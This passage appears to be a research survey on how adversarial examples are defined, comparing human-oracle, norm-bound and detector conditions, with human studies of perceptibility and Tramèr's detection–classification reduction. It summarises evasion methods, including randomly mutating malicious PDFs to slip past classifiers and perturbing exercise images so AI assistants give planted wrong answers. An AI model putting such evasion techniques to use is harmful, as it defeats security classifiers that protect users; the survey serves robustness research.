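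The noise-free assumption hardly matters for most ordinary digits, as the 99.6% agreement on MNIST suggests. It is weakest on the inputs that classifiers tend to get wrong, which are the ones attackers look for. Zhang and Evans found that leading CIFAR-10 classifiers make their errors on images with much higher label uncertainty than images picked at random.

One could also train a network to predict the votes and use its outputs as g_l, which would provide a gradient. Peterson and colleagues found that ordinary classifiers do not show human-like uncertainty on their own but can learn it from the vote distributions. Wei's team trained networks on people's answers, and in one of them the rank correlation between the network's uncertainty and people's rose from 0.08 to 0.74. However, a network that predicts the votes is itself a classifier, so a search for inputs with a high predicted L_g may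 find ones on which the prediction is wrong. Song and colleagues used a second classifier in their search to keep each picture in its intended class, but people still rejected many of the pictures meant to be 1s.

### Oracles that run a test

In some tasks, software can serve as the oracle. Xu, Qi and Evans (2016), in *Automatically Evading Classifiers*, randomly manipulated malicious PDF files to find variants that a classifier labelled harmless but that still behaved maliciously. To check the behaviour, they opened each variant in a PDF reader on a virtual machine (an isolated simulated computer) and compared its actions, including its network calls, with those of the original file. According to Wang and colleagues, the search evaded two leading PDF classifiers every time.

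This kind of oracle checks a matter of fact, so an attacker can use it without recruiting a panel of judges who might disagree. It is slow and resource-intensive, which is why people use classifiers instead. It provides no gradient, so Xu and colleagues had to search by trial and error. It can also miss malicious files, because a file that stays inactive in the test machine would look harmless, and a variant that does a different kind of damage could fail the comparison.

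Henderson, Sinha and colleagues (2018) argue in *Adversarial Gain* that malware remains malware however an attacker disguises it, whereas a small change to a sentence can change its meaning. In one of their examples, an attack added the words "cram cheesy" to a line that ranked a film among an actor's best work, and a sentiment classifier switched from positive to negative. The added words may have made the line less favourable, so it is unclear whether the classifier made a mistake. They also cite a survey by Jia and Liang, in which people sometimes changed their answers after an adversarial edit to a text.

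### Whose label is the original?

The adversarial generation problem assumes that the classifier labelled the original correctly, because both inequalities use its label, k(x). Suppose instead that 90% of people label a picture "cat" and 10% "dog", but the classifier labels it "dog". With vote shares as scores, L_g before any change is 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8. The condition on L_g fails at η = 0, and it also fails for every harmless change, because such a change leaves the votes roughly the same.

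Replacing k(x) in both inequalities with the oracle's label, the one with the highest g_l(x), would fix this but make every ordinary mistake an adversarial example. For this picture, L_g at η = 0 becomes 0.8, but L_f becomes negative because the classifier already scores "dog" above "cat". Both inequalities then hold without any perturbation.

Comparing the classifier's labels only with each other, and the oracle's only with each other, is no better. Wang and colleagues do this in their formula, which requires f₁(x) ≠ f₁(x′) for the classifier and f₂(x) = f₂(x′) for the oracle. If a faint change to a picture of a cat makes the classifier switch from "dog" to "cat", both conditions hold, even though the attacker has corrected the classifier. Wang and colleagues mention starting from a correctly classified input in their text, but their formula does not require it.

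The better repair is to require a correct start, so that the classifier's label for x is also the oracle's. The two labels then coincide, and the original inequalities work as intended. Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, build this into their definition. They write g for a "base classifier", such as human vision, and call a perturbation δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε adversarial if

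f(x) = g(x) = g(x + δ) and f(x + δ) ≠ g(x),

where f stands for the classifier's label. An initial disagreement counts as ordinary error. Suppose a classifier gets 10 of 100 images wrong, and an attacker can make it fail on 30 of the other 90 without changing the true label. The ordinary error is 10%, the adversarial risk is 30%, and no image counts towards both.

Fazlija and colleagues also require the classifier to label the original image correctly, and they assume that the image has exactly one correct label. Without the second assumption, changing the classifier's answer from "cat" to "dog" on a photograph that shows both could count as a successful attack. The definition therefore does not apply to ambiguous images or to images that the classifier already gets wrong.

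Using the classifier's own label is still common. Balli and colleagues used the model's own predictions as labels in their gradient-sign attacks to ensure that the results were adversarial with respect to that model. Such an attack can show that the model's answer is unstable, but if the original answer was wrong, the new one may be an improvement.

### Three definitions of error

Researchers also differ over what to compare the classifier's new answer with. *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (2022) notes that there is no universally agreed definition of adversarial risk. In *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) compare the three definitions introduced earlier. They write h for the classifier, x′ for the altered input and c(x) for the true label of x, so c is now a function rather than a fixed label. Under prediction change, an attack succeeds if h(x′)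 ≠ h(x); under corrupted instance, if h(x′) ≠ c(x); and under error region, if h(x′) ≠ c(x′).

Suppose a machine is dangerous if it is running and its guard is open. A classifier has learned to label it dangerous if it is running and a warning lamp is lit, because the lamp usually comes on when the guard is open. The attacker may change at most one of the three facts.

| Start | Change | True label afterwards | Classifier's answer | Prediction change | Corrupted instance | Error region |
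|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running, guard open, lamp lit | Lamp goes out | Dangerous | Safe | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Same | Guard closes | Safe | Dangerous | No | No | Yes |
| Same | Machine stops | Safe | Safe | Yes | Yes | No |
| Running, guard open, lamp out | None | Dangerous | Safe | No | Yes | Yes |
| Same | Lamp comes on | Dangerous | Dangerous | Yes | No | No |
| Same | Guard closes | Safe | Safe | No | Yes | No |

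Only the first row solves the adversarial generation problem, and all three definitions count it as a successful attack. In the second row, the guard closes and the machine becomes safe, but the classifier's answer stays the same. Only the error-region definition counts this as an error. When the machine stops, the classifier correctly changes its answer, but the other two definitions count this as a successful attack.

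In the last three rows, the classifier is wrong from the start. Turning the lamp on corrects the classifier's answer, which counts as a success under prediction change. Closing the guard makes the classifier's answer true, which counts as a success under corrupted instance.

Diochnos and colleagues name two assumptions that remove these differences. "Initial correctness", h(x) = c(x), makes the prediction-change and corrupted-instance definitions agree, as in the first three rows. "Truth proximity", c(x) = c(x′) for every nearby x′, makes the corrupted-instance and error-region definitions agree.

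The choice of definition can greatly change how robust a classifier appears. Diochnos and colleagues studied rules like those in the example, which answer "yes" only if every condition on a list holds, using random strings of yes/no entries as inputs. Under the prediction change and corrupted instance definitions, an attacker had to change, on average, about half as many entries as there were conditions in the learned rule. Under the error region definition, the average was about half the number of conditions in the learned rule or the true rule, whichever was shorter. If the learned rule has 40 conditions and the true rule has 10, an attacker needs about 20 changes under the first two definitions and about 5 under the third. The third figure is lower because a random input fails about five of the true rule's ten conditions. Changing those five entries makes the true answer "yes", while the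 learned rule almost certainly still gives "no" because other conditions are unmet.

A perfect classifier has no error region, so no attack on it can succeed under the error-region definition. Under the other two definitions, it can look fragile. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2019) gives an extreme case. The true label depends on whether a chosen set of bits contains an odd or even number of ones. Flipping any one of those bits changes the true label, and a perfect classifier changes its answer to match. An attacker who may flip one bit therefore succeeds on every input under the corrupted-instance definition.

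Suggala and colleagues trace the claim that a classifier cannot be both accurate and robust to the same flaw, a definition without an oracle condition. If two nearby inputs have different true labels, an accurate classifier must change its answer between them, and such a definition counts that change as a weakness. They proved that the conflict disappears under their definition if the oracle has the lowest error possible for the task and the learner may choose any function. Every classifier that minimises a weighted sum of ordinary error and adversarial risk then also has the lowest possible ordinary error.

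Gourdeau and colleagues prefer the error-region definition, which they call "exact in the ball", to the corrupted-instance one, "constant in the ball", where the ball is the set of inputs within the allowed distance. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) reports that researchers have studied the exact version much less. A likely reason is that it requires the true label of each altered input, so someone has to consult the oracle for every new candidate. Prediction change requires only the classifier, and corrupted instance also requires the original input's label, which comes with any labelled dataset. Athalye's search for the guacamole cat took 100 steps, and checking every step against the error-region definition would have meant asking people about 100 nearly identical pictures.

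## Three meanings of undetectable

Balda and colleagues introduced the undetectability condition to express that an adversarial perturbation changes an image so little that the naked eye sees no notable difference. To impose this, they require the oracle to keep its label, L_g > 0. When they later replace that condition with a norm bound, they explain that the change is then too small for an observer to notice. But L_g > 0 only requires the label to stay the same, so a change that people notice can still satisfy it. If an attacker draws a red stripe across a photograph of a cat, everyone sees the stripe and still answers "cat", which keeps L_g positive.

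A perturbation is label-preserving if the oracle gives x + η the same label as x, which is all that L_g > 0 requires. It is unnoticeable if people do not see that the input was altered. It is unflagged if an automatic detector of manipulated inputs does not reject x + η.

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) call it a common misunderstanding that adversarial examples are imperceptible by definition. Under that definition, nobody could make an adversarial example for people, because an image that changes a person's answer has changed what that person perceives. For their own experiments, Elsayed and colleagues chose perturbations that people could see but that left the class of the image unchanged.

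### Why none of the three guarantees another

Suppose an attacker recolours the wall behind a cat from white to violet. The change is label-preserving, since the label is still "cat", but anyone who compares the two pictures will notice it. Someone who sees only the violet version may suspect nothing, since walls come in many colours, as Fazlija and colleagues point out. "Unnoticeable" can therefore mean that people see no difference between two images, or that they see no sign of alteration in one. Fazlija and colleagues use the second sense, which suits most attacks better because the person looking at the altered image seldom has the original.

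A change can also be unnoticeable and still alter the label. Suppose 51% of people read one of Wei and colleagues' ambiguous digits as a 3 and 49% read it as a 5, so that L_g for "3" is 0.02. Darkening one stroke too faintly for anyone to see might reverse the two shares and change L_g to −0.02.

A faint regular pattern, one brightness level deep, is invisible to people but easy for a program to find, so people would accept an image that a detector rejects. An attacker could also replace the photograph of the cat with an unedited photograph of a dog, so that the perturbation is the difference between the two files. No detector should flag the new image and no person would see signs of editing, but the true label has changed. The classifier's new answer, "dog", is correct, and only the condition L_g > 0 rules this out as an adversarial example.

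### Asking people whether an image was altered

The definition that Fazlija and colleagues give in *SCOOTER* covers attacks whose changes to the pixels have no norm bound, such as recolouring. For an original x that the classifier labels correctly, the altered image x′ must satisfy three requirements:

1. People's most frequent label for x′ is the same as for x.
2. The classifier gives x′ a different label from the one people give it.
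3. |E[R_H(x′)] − E[R_H(x)]| ≤ Δ, where R_H is a human rating of how modified an image looks and Δ is a tolerance.

In the third requirement, E stands for the average, and the original images come from the collection the attacker started with. The requirement therefore compares altered images with that collection, not with an ideal of photographic realism. Many photographs in ImageNet, the standard collection used in the study, have low resolution and odd lighting, so an altered image can have these faults and still meet the requirement.

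Ratings ran from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"), and the tolerance was 0.2. Fazlija and colleagues chose that figure after measuring how much the average rating of real images varied across millions of simulated random subsets of their participants. Because the test uses averages over all of an attack's images, an attack can fail even if nobody could tell that some of those images were modified.

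They tested six attacks on a ResNet-50 image classifier trained to resist small perturbations. Of the 599 people they invited, 346 passed the checks for colour vision, comprehension and attention. Each of them rated 50 real photographs and 50 images altered by one attack, which gave 34,600 ratings in all. The software drew the two sets independently, so participants rarely saw both versions of a picture.

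The researchers used an equivalence test because an ordinary significance test can easily miss a real difference between two averages when the study is small. The equivalence test starts from the assumption that the averages differ by more than 0.2. An attack passes only if the data rule out a difference that large in either direction, and none of the six attacks did.

| Attack | Images on which it fooled the classifier | Mean rating, altered | Mean rating, real | Gap | Altered images that GPT-4o rated as modified |
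|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticAdv (shifts hue and saturation) | 14% | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 | 89% |
| cAdv (recolours regions) | 31% | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 | 90% |
| Natural Color Fool (recolours regions from realistic palettes) | 92% | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 | 95% |
| DiffAttack (uses an image generator) | 45% | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 | 89% |
| AdvPP (uses an image generator) | 8% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 | 29% |
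| ACA (uses an image generator) | 43% | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 | 61% |

Failing an equivalence test does not prove a difference, but the gaps here are 5 to 14 times the tolerance. AdvPP has the smallest gap, partly because the people who rated its images also trusted the real photographs less than the other groups did.

The results may still exaggerate how visible such attacks are in ordinary life. Participants had just read an explanation of common ways to modify images and were looking for signs of modification. A robust classifier may also force an attack to make larger changes, as Fazlija and colleagues acknowledge. In the main task, participants judged only whether images had been modified, so it tests the third requirement and not the first. This limitation matters most for ACA, whose outputs are new images that only vaguely resemble the originals.

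A full study of one attack costs about £215, so Fazlija and colleagues tried OpenAI's GPT-4o as a substitute, at about $5 for nearly 3,000 images. It rated 96% of the real photographs as real and flagged roughly nine in ten altered images from four of the attacks. It did worst on AdvPP, the attack that people also found hardest to spot, and on average rated those images as real. A cheap screen like this can rule out a crude attack, but passing it is little evidence that people won't notice the changes. The AdvPP images are also a practical example of changes that people notice but an automated check doesn't flag.

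Automatic measures of image quality matched human ratings less closely than GPT-4o did. A ranking that combined eight of these measures put Natural Color Fool first, although people rated its images lowest.

### Asking people whether the content is the same

Braun, Grebe and colleagues (2026) got nearly the opposite result in a study of a different question, *Fighting Fire with Fire*. They altered the pictures in multiple-choice exercises so that AI assistants would give particular wrong answers. A teacher who found many of those answers in a student's homework would have evidence of copying. Each colour value could change by up to 16 of its 255 levels, and the average change was 11. On a standard index of structural similarity, where identical images score 1, the altered pictures scored 0.58.

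Three annotators compared 300 originals with their altered versions, without knowing which was which, and judged whether both had the same answerable content. Of the 900 judgments, 92.8% were "same", 5.2% "unsure" and 2.1% "different". Excluding the unsure judgments, 97.8% were "same".

Braun and colleagues also ran an equivalence test. Five researchers saw either the original or the altered version of each exercise and estimated how likely an honest student was to choose the planted wrong answer. Their estimates were 2.75 percentage points higher for the altered versions, with a 90% confidence interval from 1.6 to 3.9. The interval is within the 5-point tolerance the team had set in advance, but it excludes zero, so the alterations may have made the exercises slightly more misleading for people too.

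These tests measure label preservation. Nobody asked the annotators whether they could see that a picture had changed, and with changes of this size many probably could. That hardly matters for a homework exercise, because students only need to read the diagram. But an attacker who wants to get a doctored photograph past a human moderator needs changes that people don't notice, which is the property *SCOOTER* measures.

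### Perturbations that sway people

Both studies assume that people have settled answers and that a perturbation made for machines doesn't change them. Elsayed and colleagues tested the second assumption. They gave each of ten neural networks a first layer that imitates the blurring of the human retina, then made perturbations that fooled all ten at once. In the main tests, the perturbations changed each colour value by at most 32 of 255 levels. Thirty-eight people then saw each picture for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a burst of random patterns, and pressed one of two buttons, such as "cat" or "dog".

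A drop in accuracy could mean only that noise makes pictures harder to read. As a control, the researchers flipped each perturbation upside down before adding it, which keeps the amount of noise but breaks its alignment with the picture. People made more mistakes with the aligned version. In another condition, with changes of up to 40 levels, neither of the available answers was right. For example, people saw an aeroplane with a perturbation towards "dog" and had to choose between "dog" and "cat". In all three pairs of classes, people chose the target class more than half the time, so the perturbation carried some information about its target.

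*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports an increase in errors of 4 to 9 percentage points over the upside-down control. The effect size (Cohen's d) was 0.66, so the average difference was about two-thirds of a standard deviation. The paper shares several authors with the earlier one. Its participant numbers match those of Elsayed and colleagues in every comparison, so this is apparently the same data and not a replication.

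Their new experiments removed the time limit and used much smaller changes, from 2 to 16 levels. Participants saw two altered versions of the same picture and chose the one that looked more like, say, a cat. In the most careful version, the picture showed neither of two classes, and one copy was perturbed towards the first class and the other towards the second. Participants chose differently between the same two images depending on which class the question named, which a general preference for the sharper or cleaner image could not explain.

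Even at 2 levels, the perturbations had a very small but reliable effect. People chose the image that the perturbation favoured on 52% of trials, compared with 50% for guessing, with a Cohen's d of about 0.2. A neural network that was not used to make the perturbations chose that image on 85.3% of trials. When participants only had to name the object in a single altered picture, they made relatively few errors even at 16 levels.

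For an ordinary picture, then, L_g keeps its sign. The experiment does show that people's underlying preferences shift even when their labels don't. Such comparisons could in principle supply the gradual oracle scores that vote shares lack when everyone agrees, but they would take an impractical number of judgments. An 80% chance of telling a true rate of 52% from 50%, at the usual 5% significance level, requires about 4,900 judgments, and a search would need that many for each small step. A two-point shift is harmless for a clear picture of a cat but could reverse the majority on the 51-to-49 digit.

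Perturbations have larger effects on people when they are made with networks trained on adversarial examples. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) used such networks in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*. People saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and chose among nine categories of animal. The 2-norm of each perturbation was limited to 30, a range in which random noise does not affect people's answers. If colour values run from 0 to 1, a perturbation at this limit typically changes each value by about 0.08. The guacamole cat's perturbation was much smaller, with a 2-norm of at most about 4.

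About 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original category. When the perturbation targeted a particular category, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Perturbations of the same size from an ordinary network had almost no effect. In follow-up tests, the disruption was much the same at viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds, so a very short glimpse does not explain it. For most of these images, L_g is negative for the people tested, so the altered image does not solve the adversarial generation problem.

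Studies disagree about whether adversarial images fool people who have unlimited time to look. Elsayed and colleagues judged that their perturbations generally did not fool people who could look for longer. Their evidence was mainly inspection of the images, plus an email survey of 13 participants about a spider that many people had briefly taken for a snake. In a later test with 50 participants and no time limit, Veerabadran and colleagues found error rates of 13.5% with the aligned perturbations and 8.9% with the control, at 32 levels. They concede that the perturbation may simply have hidden useful parts of the picture. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) reports that images made by common attack methods fool people who have enough time. One participant described an attack as blurring part of the object into the background. Robustness tests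 normally keep the original label for such images, so they count a classifier as wrong even when people might give the same answer.

Other studies test whether people can guess what a machine will answer, which is easier than being fooled. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reports that they can, for images ranging from patterns of television static to photographs and 3D objects. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* attributes much of this agreement to educated guesses from superficial features such as colour, helped by the short list of possible answers. When its experiments controlled for such factors, agreement fell to near chance. This is a fair criticism of forced choices in general, but it applies less to the study by Veerabadran and colleagues, in which participants chose differently between the same two images when the question changed.

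### What this means for a fixed oracle

The oracle of Wang, Gao and Qi gives each input one label, but in these experiments the label depends on how long people look, which answers they may give and who they are. The experiment by Elsayed and colleagues can even be treated as an adversarial generation problem with people as both classifier and oracle. The classifier f is a person who sees the spider for 63 milliseconds, and the oracle g is a person who can look at it for as long as they like. The perturbation succeeds if the first person says "snake" and the second still says "spider". L_f and L_g have definite values here only if the viewing time is stated.

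Differences between people challenge the idea of a single oracle more directly. Wei and colleagues fitted networks to individual participants, then used pairs of these networks to generate digits on which the two corresponding people should disagree. The pairs of people gave different answers on these digits significantly more often than on a random baseline.

For most inputs, a simple remedy is to specify the viewing conditions and the panel in the definition of g, and to avoid images on which a reasonable panel would disagree, as *SCOOTER* does.

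A robust network may not follow human judgment closely enough to serve as the oracle and provide its scores and gradients, even though the results of Gaziv and colleagues suggest that such networks can steer people. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested how closely robust networks match people's choices. They took four highly robust image classifiers and, for each pair, searched an image generator for pictures that the two networks confidently put in different classes. Sixty people then chose between the two classes for a share of the 1,008 pictures. The majority answer of the other participants predicted a person's choice 85.0% to 86.8% of the time, compared with 48.6% to 51.3% for the four networks.

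The second figure is less bad than it sounds, because the average for the four networks has to be about 50%. On every picture, the two networks give opposite answers, so exactly one of them agrees with the person. The experiment does show that none of the four stood out. A network that shared people's judgments would have scored near 85%, and its rivals would have scored well below 50%. Better evidence comes from 17 other robust networks that were not used to make the pictures. They agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. A robust network evidently shares enough with human vision that images made with it can change people's answers, but a search that used its scores as g_l would often end at images to which people give another label.

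### The detector as a third constraint

When a system screens its inputs, the attacker has to satisfy a further condition. Let D be a classifier that can also answer ⊥, meaning "rejected". The attacker now needs a perturbation for which D gives a wrong label, the oracle keeps the right one, and

D(x + η) ≠ ⊥.

This condition does not involve people. It can only remove solutions, and if it removed every solution within the relevant distance, the system would be secure without having to classify altered inputs correctly. Early detectors proved unreliable, even though this makes detection look easier than correct classification.

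Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, explains why one should have expected this. He calls D robust on an input x with true label y, at distance ε, if

D(x) = y, and D(x′) is either y or ⊥ for every x′ within ε of x.

The first part stops a detector from doing well by rejecting everything. Tramèr's Theorem 4 states that anyone with such a detector can build an ordinary classifier, with no option to reject, that is robust at distance ε/2. The new classifier makes no more errors than D on unaltered inputs, and attacks within ε/2 succeed against it no more often than attacks within ε succeed against D.

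The construction first runs D on a possibly altered input x′ and uses the label if D returns one. If D rejects x′, the construction searches all inputs within ε/2 of x′ for one that D does not reject, and uses the label D gives that input.

Suppose D is robust at 8/255 on a picture of a cat, meaning that D either rejects any picture within that distance or labels it "cat". An attacker moves the picture by 4/255, to a point that D rejects. The search covers every picture within 4/255 of the altered one. It will find a picture that D accepts, because the original is in that range and D labels it "cat". It may find a different picture first, but that picture is at most 4/255 + 4/255 = 8/255 from the original, so D must label it "cat" too.

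Half the distance is lost because the two steps are added. The same halving occurs in error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

The new classifier needs a lot of computing time. For a deep network, searching for an input that D accepts is a non-convex problem in hundreds of thousands of dimensions, and no known method solves it reliably. Tramèr therefore offers the theorem as a check on published claims, not as a way to build classifiers. The construction uses an existing detector and needs no further training data. As far as researchers know, lack of data limits robust classifiers more than lack of computing power does, so an extremely robust classifier would be a surprise even if it ran very slowly. Tramèr admits that this is a judgment from current evidence, and a way of turning extra computation into robustness would weaken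 the argument.

Tramèr applied the check to 14 published detectors. The results claimed for 12 of them implied a classifier far more robust than any then known. For example, one paper reported that its detector for CIFAR-10 photographs had 75% robust accuracy against changes with a 2-norm of up to 2.9. By the theorem, that implies a classifier with 75% robust accuracy against changes of up to 1.45, where the best existing classifier reached 30%. None of the 12 papers mentioned such a breakthrough. It is more likely that the tests were too weak. Tramèr notes that most of the papers tested their detectors only against a fixed set of attacks that took no account of the detector.

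The reduction also works in reverse. A classifier that is robust at ε/2 can be turned into a detector that is robust at ε by rejecting every input that has a differently labelled input within ε/2. This again requires a computationally demanding search, and it lowers accuracy because the detector also rejects unaltered inputs near a boundary. Together, the two theorems imply that the ability to reject inputs roughly doubles the distance at which a system can be robust. Results for systems with mathematical guarantees, which do not depend on the strength of the attacks tried, fit this well. One classifier had a guaranteed accuracy of 39% on CIFAR-10 for changes of up to 4/255, and a separately developed detector had 37% for changes of up to 8/255.

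The argument requires a distance measure under which two steps of ε/2 never add up to more than ε. The p-norms have this property, but the usual measure for stickers and patches, the number of neighbouring pixels they cover, does not. The theorem therefore does not apply to detectors of stickers and patches.

Tramèr's definition of robustness also uses the original label y for every change within ε, and so assumes that all such changes preserve the true label. One of the 14 papers reported results on handwritten digits for changes with a 2-norm of up to 8.9, which is more than the average distance from a digit to the nearest example of a different digit. An attacker allowed changes that large can turn a 3 into a genuine 5. If the detector accepts the image and labels it "5", this counts as a failure under the definition, although the detector is right and L_g is negative.

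## Replacing the oracle with a limit on the size of the change

No search program can evaluate a human oracle's scores at every step, so Balda and colleagues replace the condition L_g > 0 with

‖η‖_p ≤ ε.

A computer can check this limit quickly, and for p ≥ 1 the perturbations within it form a convex set, which makes the search much easier. The substitution assumes that the oracle's label stays the same for every perturbation within the limit. Balda and colleagues ask only that ε be "sufficiently small", but how small it has to be depends on two properties of the oracle.

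### When the limit is safe

The first property is L_g(x, 0), the oracle's margin on the unaltered input. The second is how fast the oracle's scores can move. Suppose that, for every rival label l, the difference g_c − g_l changes by at most C for each unit of norm. Then any perturbation within the limit satisfies

g_c(x + η) − g_l(x + η) ≥ g_c(x) − g_l(x) − C‖η‖_p ≥ L_g(x, 0) − Cε.

This holds for every rival, including the strongest, so L_g(x, η) is at least L_g(x, 0) − Cε. Any ε below L_g(x, 0)/C therefore preserves the label.

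If the scores are vote shares, a digit that 90% of people read as a 3 and 10% as a 5 has a margin of 0.8. If that margin can change by at most 0.2 per unit of 2-norm, any ε below 4 is safe. For a digit that people split on 51 to 49, the margin is 0.02 and ε has to be below 0.1. A single ε for a whole dataset is safe only if it is small enough for the most ambiguous picture in it.

Nobody knows C for people, and L_g is unknown for most pictures. A panel can estimate the margin of one picture, but C is a maximum over all possible changes, so an experiment can only give a lower bound, which depends on the changes the experimenter tries. For example, Gaziv and colleagues found that small perturbations made with ordinary networks leave people's answers stable, while equally small ones made with robust networks strongly disrupt them.

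Few researchers have tried to justify the assumption. In *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) surveyed 32 papers and found 27 widely cited ones that used p-norms of pixel changes. About half of the 27 did so because other papers had, a fifth assumed without evidence that p-norms match human perception, and the rest gave no reason.

### Large harmless changes and small harmful ones

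A norm bound could replace the oracle exactly only if it included every harmless change and excluded every harmful one. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, argue that neither condition holds.

Slight rotations and shifts are the standard examples of harmless changes that a norm bound excludes. They move the edges of an object across the pixel grid, so many pixel values change a lot although the picture looks almost the same. For two small photographs of a dog and a horse, Sharif and colleagues report that such changes had 2-norms of at least 15.8, where the largest possible value is 55.4. At least one colour value in each photograph changed by 0.87 or more on a scale from 0 to 1.

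Recolouring is another example. Hosseini and Poovendran (2018), in *Semantic Adversarial Examples*, shifted the hue and colourfulness of all pixels by the same amounts and kept each pixel's brightness value. They tried up to 1,000 random shifts per photograph. The accuracy of an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier fell from 93.6% to 5.7%. The accuracy of a network trained to resist norm-bounded attacks fell from 87.3% to 8.4%, so robustness to small changes gave it almost no protection from this large one. Hosseini and Poovendran did not ask a panel to label the images, but the objects in their printed examples are still easy to recognise.

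To test whether small changes are always harmless, Sharif and colleagues showed each of 399 people one of three kinds of image: unaltered images, the results of an ordinary attack on a neural network, or images altered by a similar amount but meant to mislead people too. For the third kind, a team member altered the digits by hand in a photo editor, and the researchers altered the photographs using a gradient search that favoured low structural similarity to the original. In the 2-norm study the search started from an image with low similarity, and in the infinity-norm study it reduced the similarity after each step. The 0-norm in the table is the number of changed pixels.

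| Limit | Pictures | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy after an ordinary attack | Accuracy after changes meant to mislead people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0-norm, 4–5% of pixels on average | Handwritten digits | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| 2-norm of 6 | CIFAR-10 photographs | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| Infinity-norm of 0.1 | CIFAR-10 photographs | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The digits are the clearest case. People were almost always wrong about the edited ones but still felt sure of their answers, presumably because changing a few well-chosen pixels had turned one digit into another. With the photographs, average confidence dropped to about 3 on a 5-point scale, so many of those images were probably just hard to read. The infinity-norm limit was also large, about three times the usual 8/255 for CIFAR-10.

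Even the usual limit does not guarantee that the original label still fits the changed image. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* describes a network that kept 74% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, a record at the time. From a human study of images that fooled this network, the paper estimates that the original label no longer fits roughly 10% of the attacked data. It also extrapolates from many training runs that robust accuracy would level off near 90%, even with unlimited computing power. The two figures come from unrelated methods and the human study was small, so their agreement may be partly luck. But if the human estimate is right, a classifier that agreed with people on every image would still be marked wrong on about 10% of this benchmark.

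Even the weaker claim that a p-norm measures what people notice, rather than how they label, conflicts with an experiment by Sen and colleagues. Participants viewed photographs of a panda, a macaw and a cat, strengthened a perturbation step by step, and stopped when the picture first looked different from the original. The 42 who passed the attention checks saw, among others, two perturbations of the cat that each changed 288 red values, scattered at random in one case and around the eyes in the other. If s values all change by a, the p-norm is a·s^(1/p). Since s was the same in both cases, people would have stopped at the same a if any p-norm matched perception. The median stopping point was 62 levels for the scattered dots and 37 for the eyes.

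The comparison is elegant because it gives evidence against the p-norm for every value of p at once. Of the measures that Sen and colleagues tried, the 3-norm matched people's judgments most closely, but it still didn't match them well, and neither did structural similarity or a comparison of neural-network features.

### Two opposite errors

A defender who trains a classifier to keep its answer within ε of each training image takes over the same assumption. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, examine what happens when it fails. They distinguish two kinds of adversarial example, both starting from a correctly classified input x and both within ε of it:

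- In a sensitivity-based example, the classifier changes its answer. The definition takes for granted that the oracle does not.
- In an invariance-based example, the oracle changes its label to another class and the classifier keeps its old answer.

In the notation of the adversarial generation problem, a genuine sensitivity-based example has L_f < 0 and L_g > 0, while an invariance-based one has L_f > 0 and L_g < 0. The machine described earlier is an invariance-based example because closing its guard makes it safe, but the classifier still labels it dangerous.

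Let ε*(x) be the size of the smallest change that gives x a different true class. Tramèr and colleagues draw an input at this distance from the oracle's boundary, at the centre of a circle of radius ε in which the classifier always gives the same answer. If the circle stops short of the boundary, the classifier may misclassify inputs outside the circle that are further away in other directions but still have the original label. If the circle crosses the boundary, it includes inputs of another class, which the classifier must misclassify.

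Suppose a stroke with a 2-norm of 3 turns a particular handwritten 3 into a 5, while shifting the 3 two pixels sideways produces a change with a 2-norm of 8 and leaves it a 3. A classifier that is robust up to ε = 2 may misclassify the shifted digit. One that is robust up to ε = 8 classifies the shifted digit correctly but must also classify the 5 as a 3. No value of ε rules out both errors, even for this one digit. Using the same ε for every input adds another problem, because ε*(x) varies between inputs.

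The same thing happens with photographs. Tramèr and colleagues covered a goldfinch with a pineapple, which changed the image by a 2-norm of 19. Random noise of the same norm was imperceptible.

Their experiments used MNIST digits, the only images on which anyone had then achieved strong robustness to sizeable changes. To find a small change that altered a digit's class, their program took digits of other classes from the training set, rotated, shifted, sheared and resized them, and chose the one closest to the digit being altered. Under the 0-norm, it grouped the differing pixels into clusters and tried changing only some of the clusters, so turning an 8 into a 3 might mean erasing only one part of the loop. Under the infinity-norm, it blended the digit towards the chosen one as far as ε allowed. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand.

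Forty people then labelled the results, mixed with unaltered digits. An attempt counted as successful if at least 70% of people agreed on a label other than the original. Under the 0-norm, the program succeeded on 55 of 100 digits, changing about 26 pixels on average. Under the infinity-norm, it succeeded on 21 at ε = 0.3 and 37 at ε = 0.4. At ε = 0.4, 88% of the handmade changes succeeded, so the program's figures greatly understate how many digits can change class within the limit.

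The table compares two measures for three networks. Standard robust accuracy is the share of digits that a network still classifies with their original test label under an ordinary attack. The other columns show how often the network's label matched the one people gave, on digits that people had relabelled. Binary-ABS is a published robust classifier, and the last network was trained on PGD attacks with ε = 0.3.

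| Network | Standard robust accuracy, ε = 0.3 | Agreement with people, ε = 0.3 | Standard robust accuracy, ε = 0.4 | Agreement with people, ε = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0% | 33% | 0% | 51% |
| Binary-ABS | 77% | 0% | 60% | 8% |
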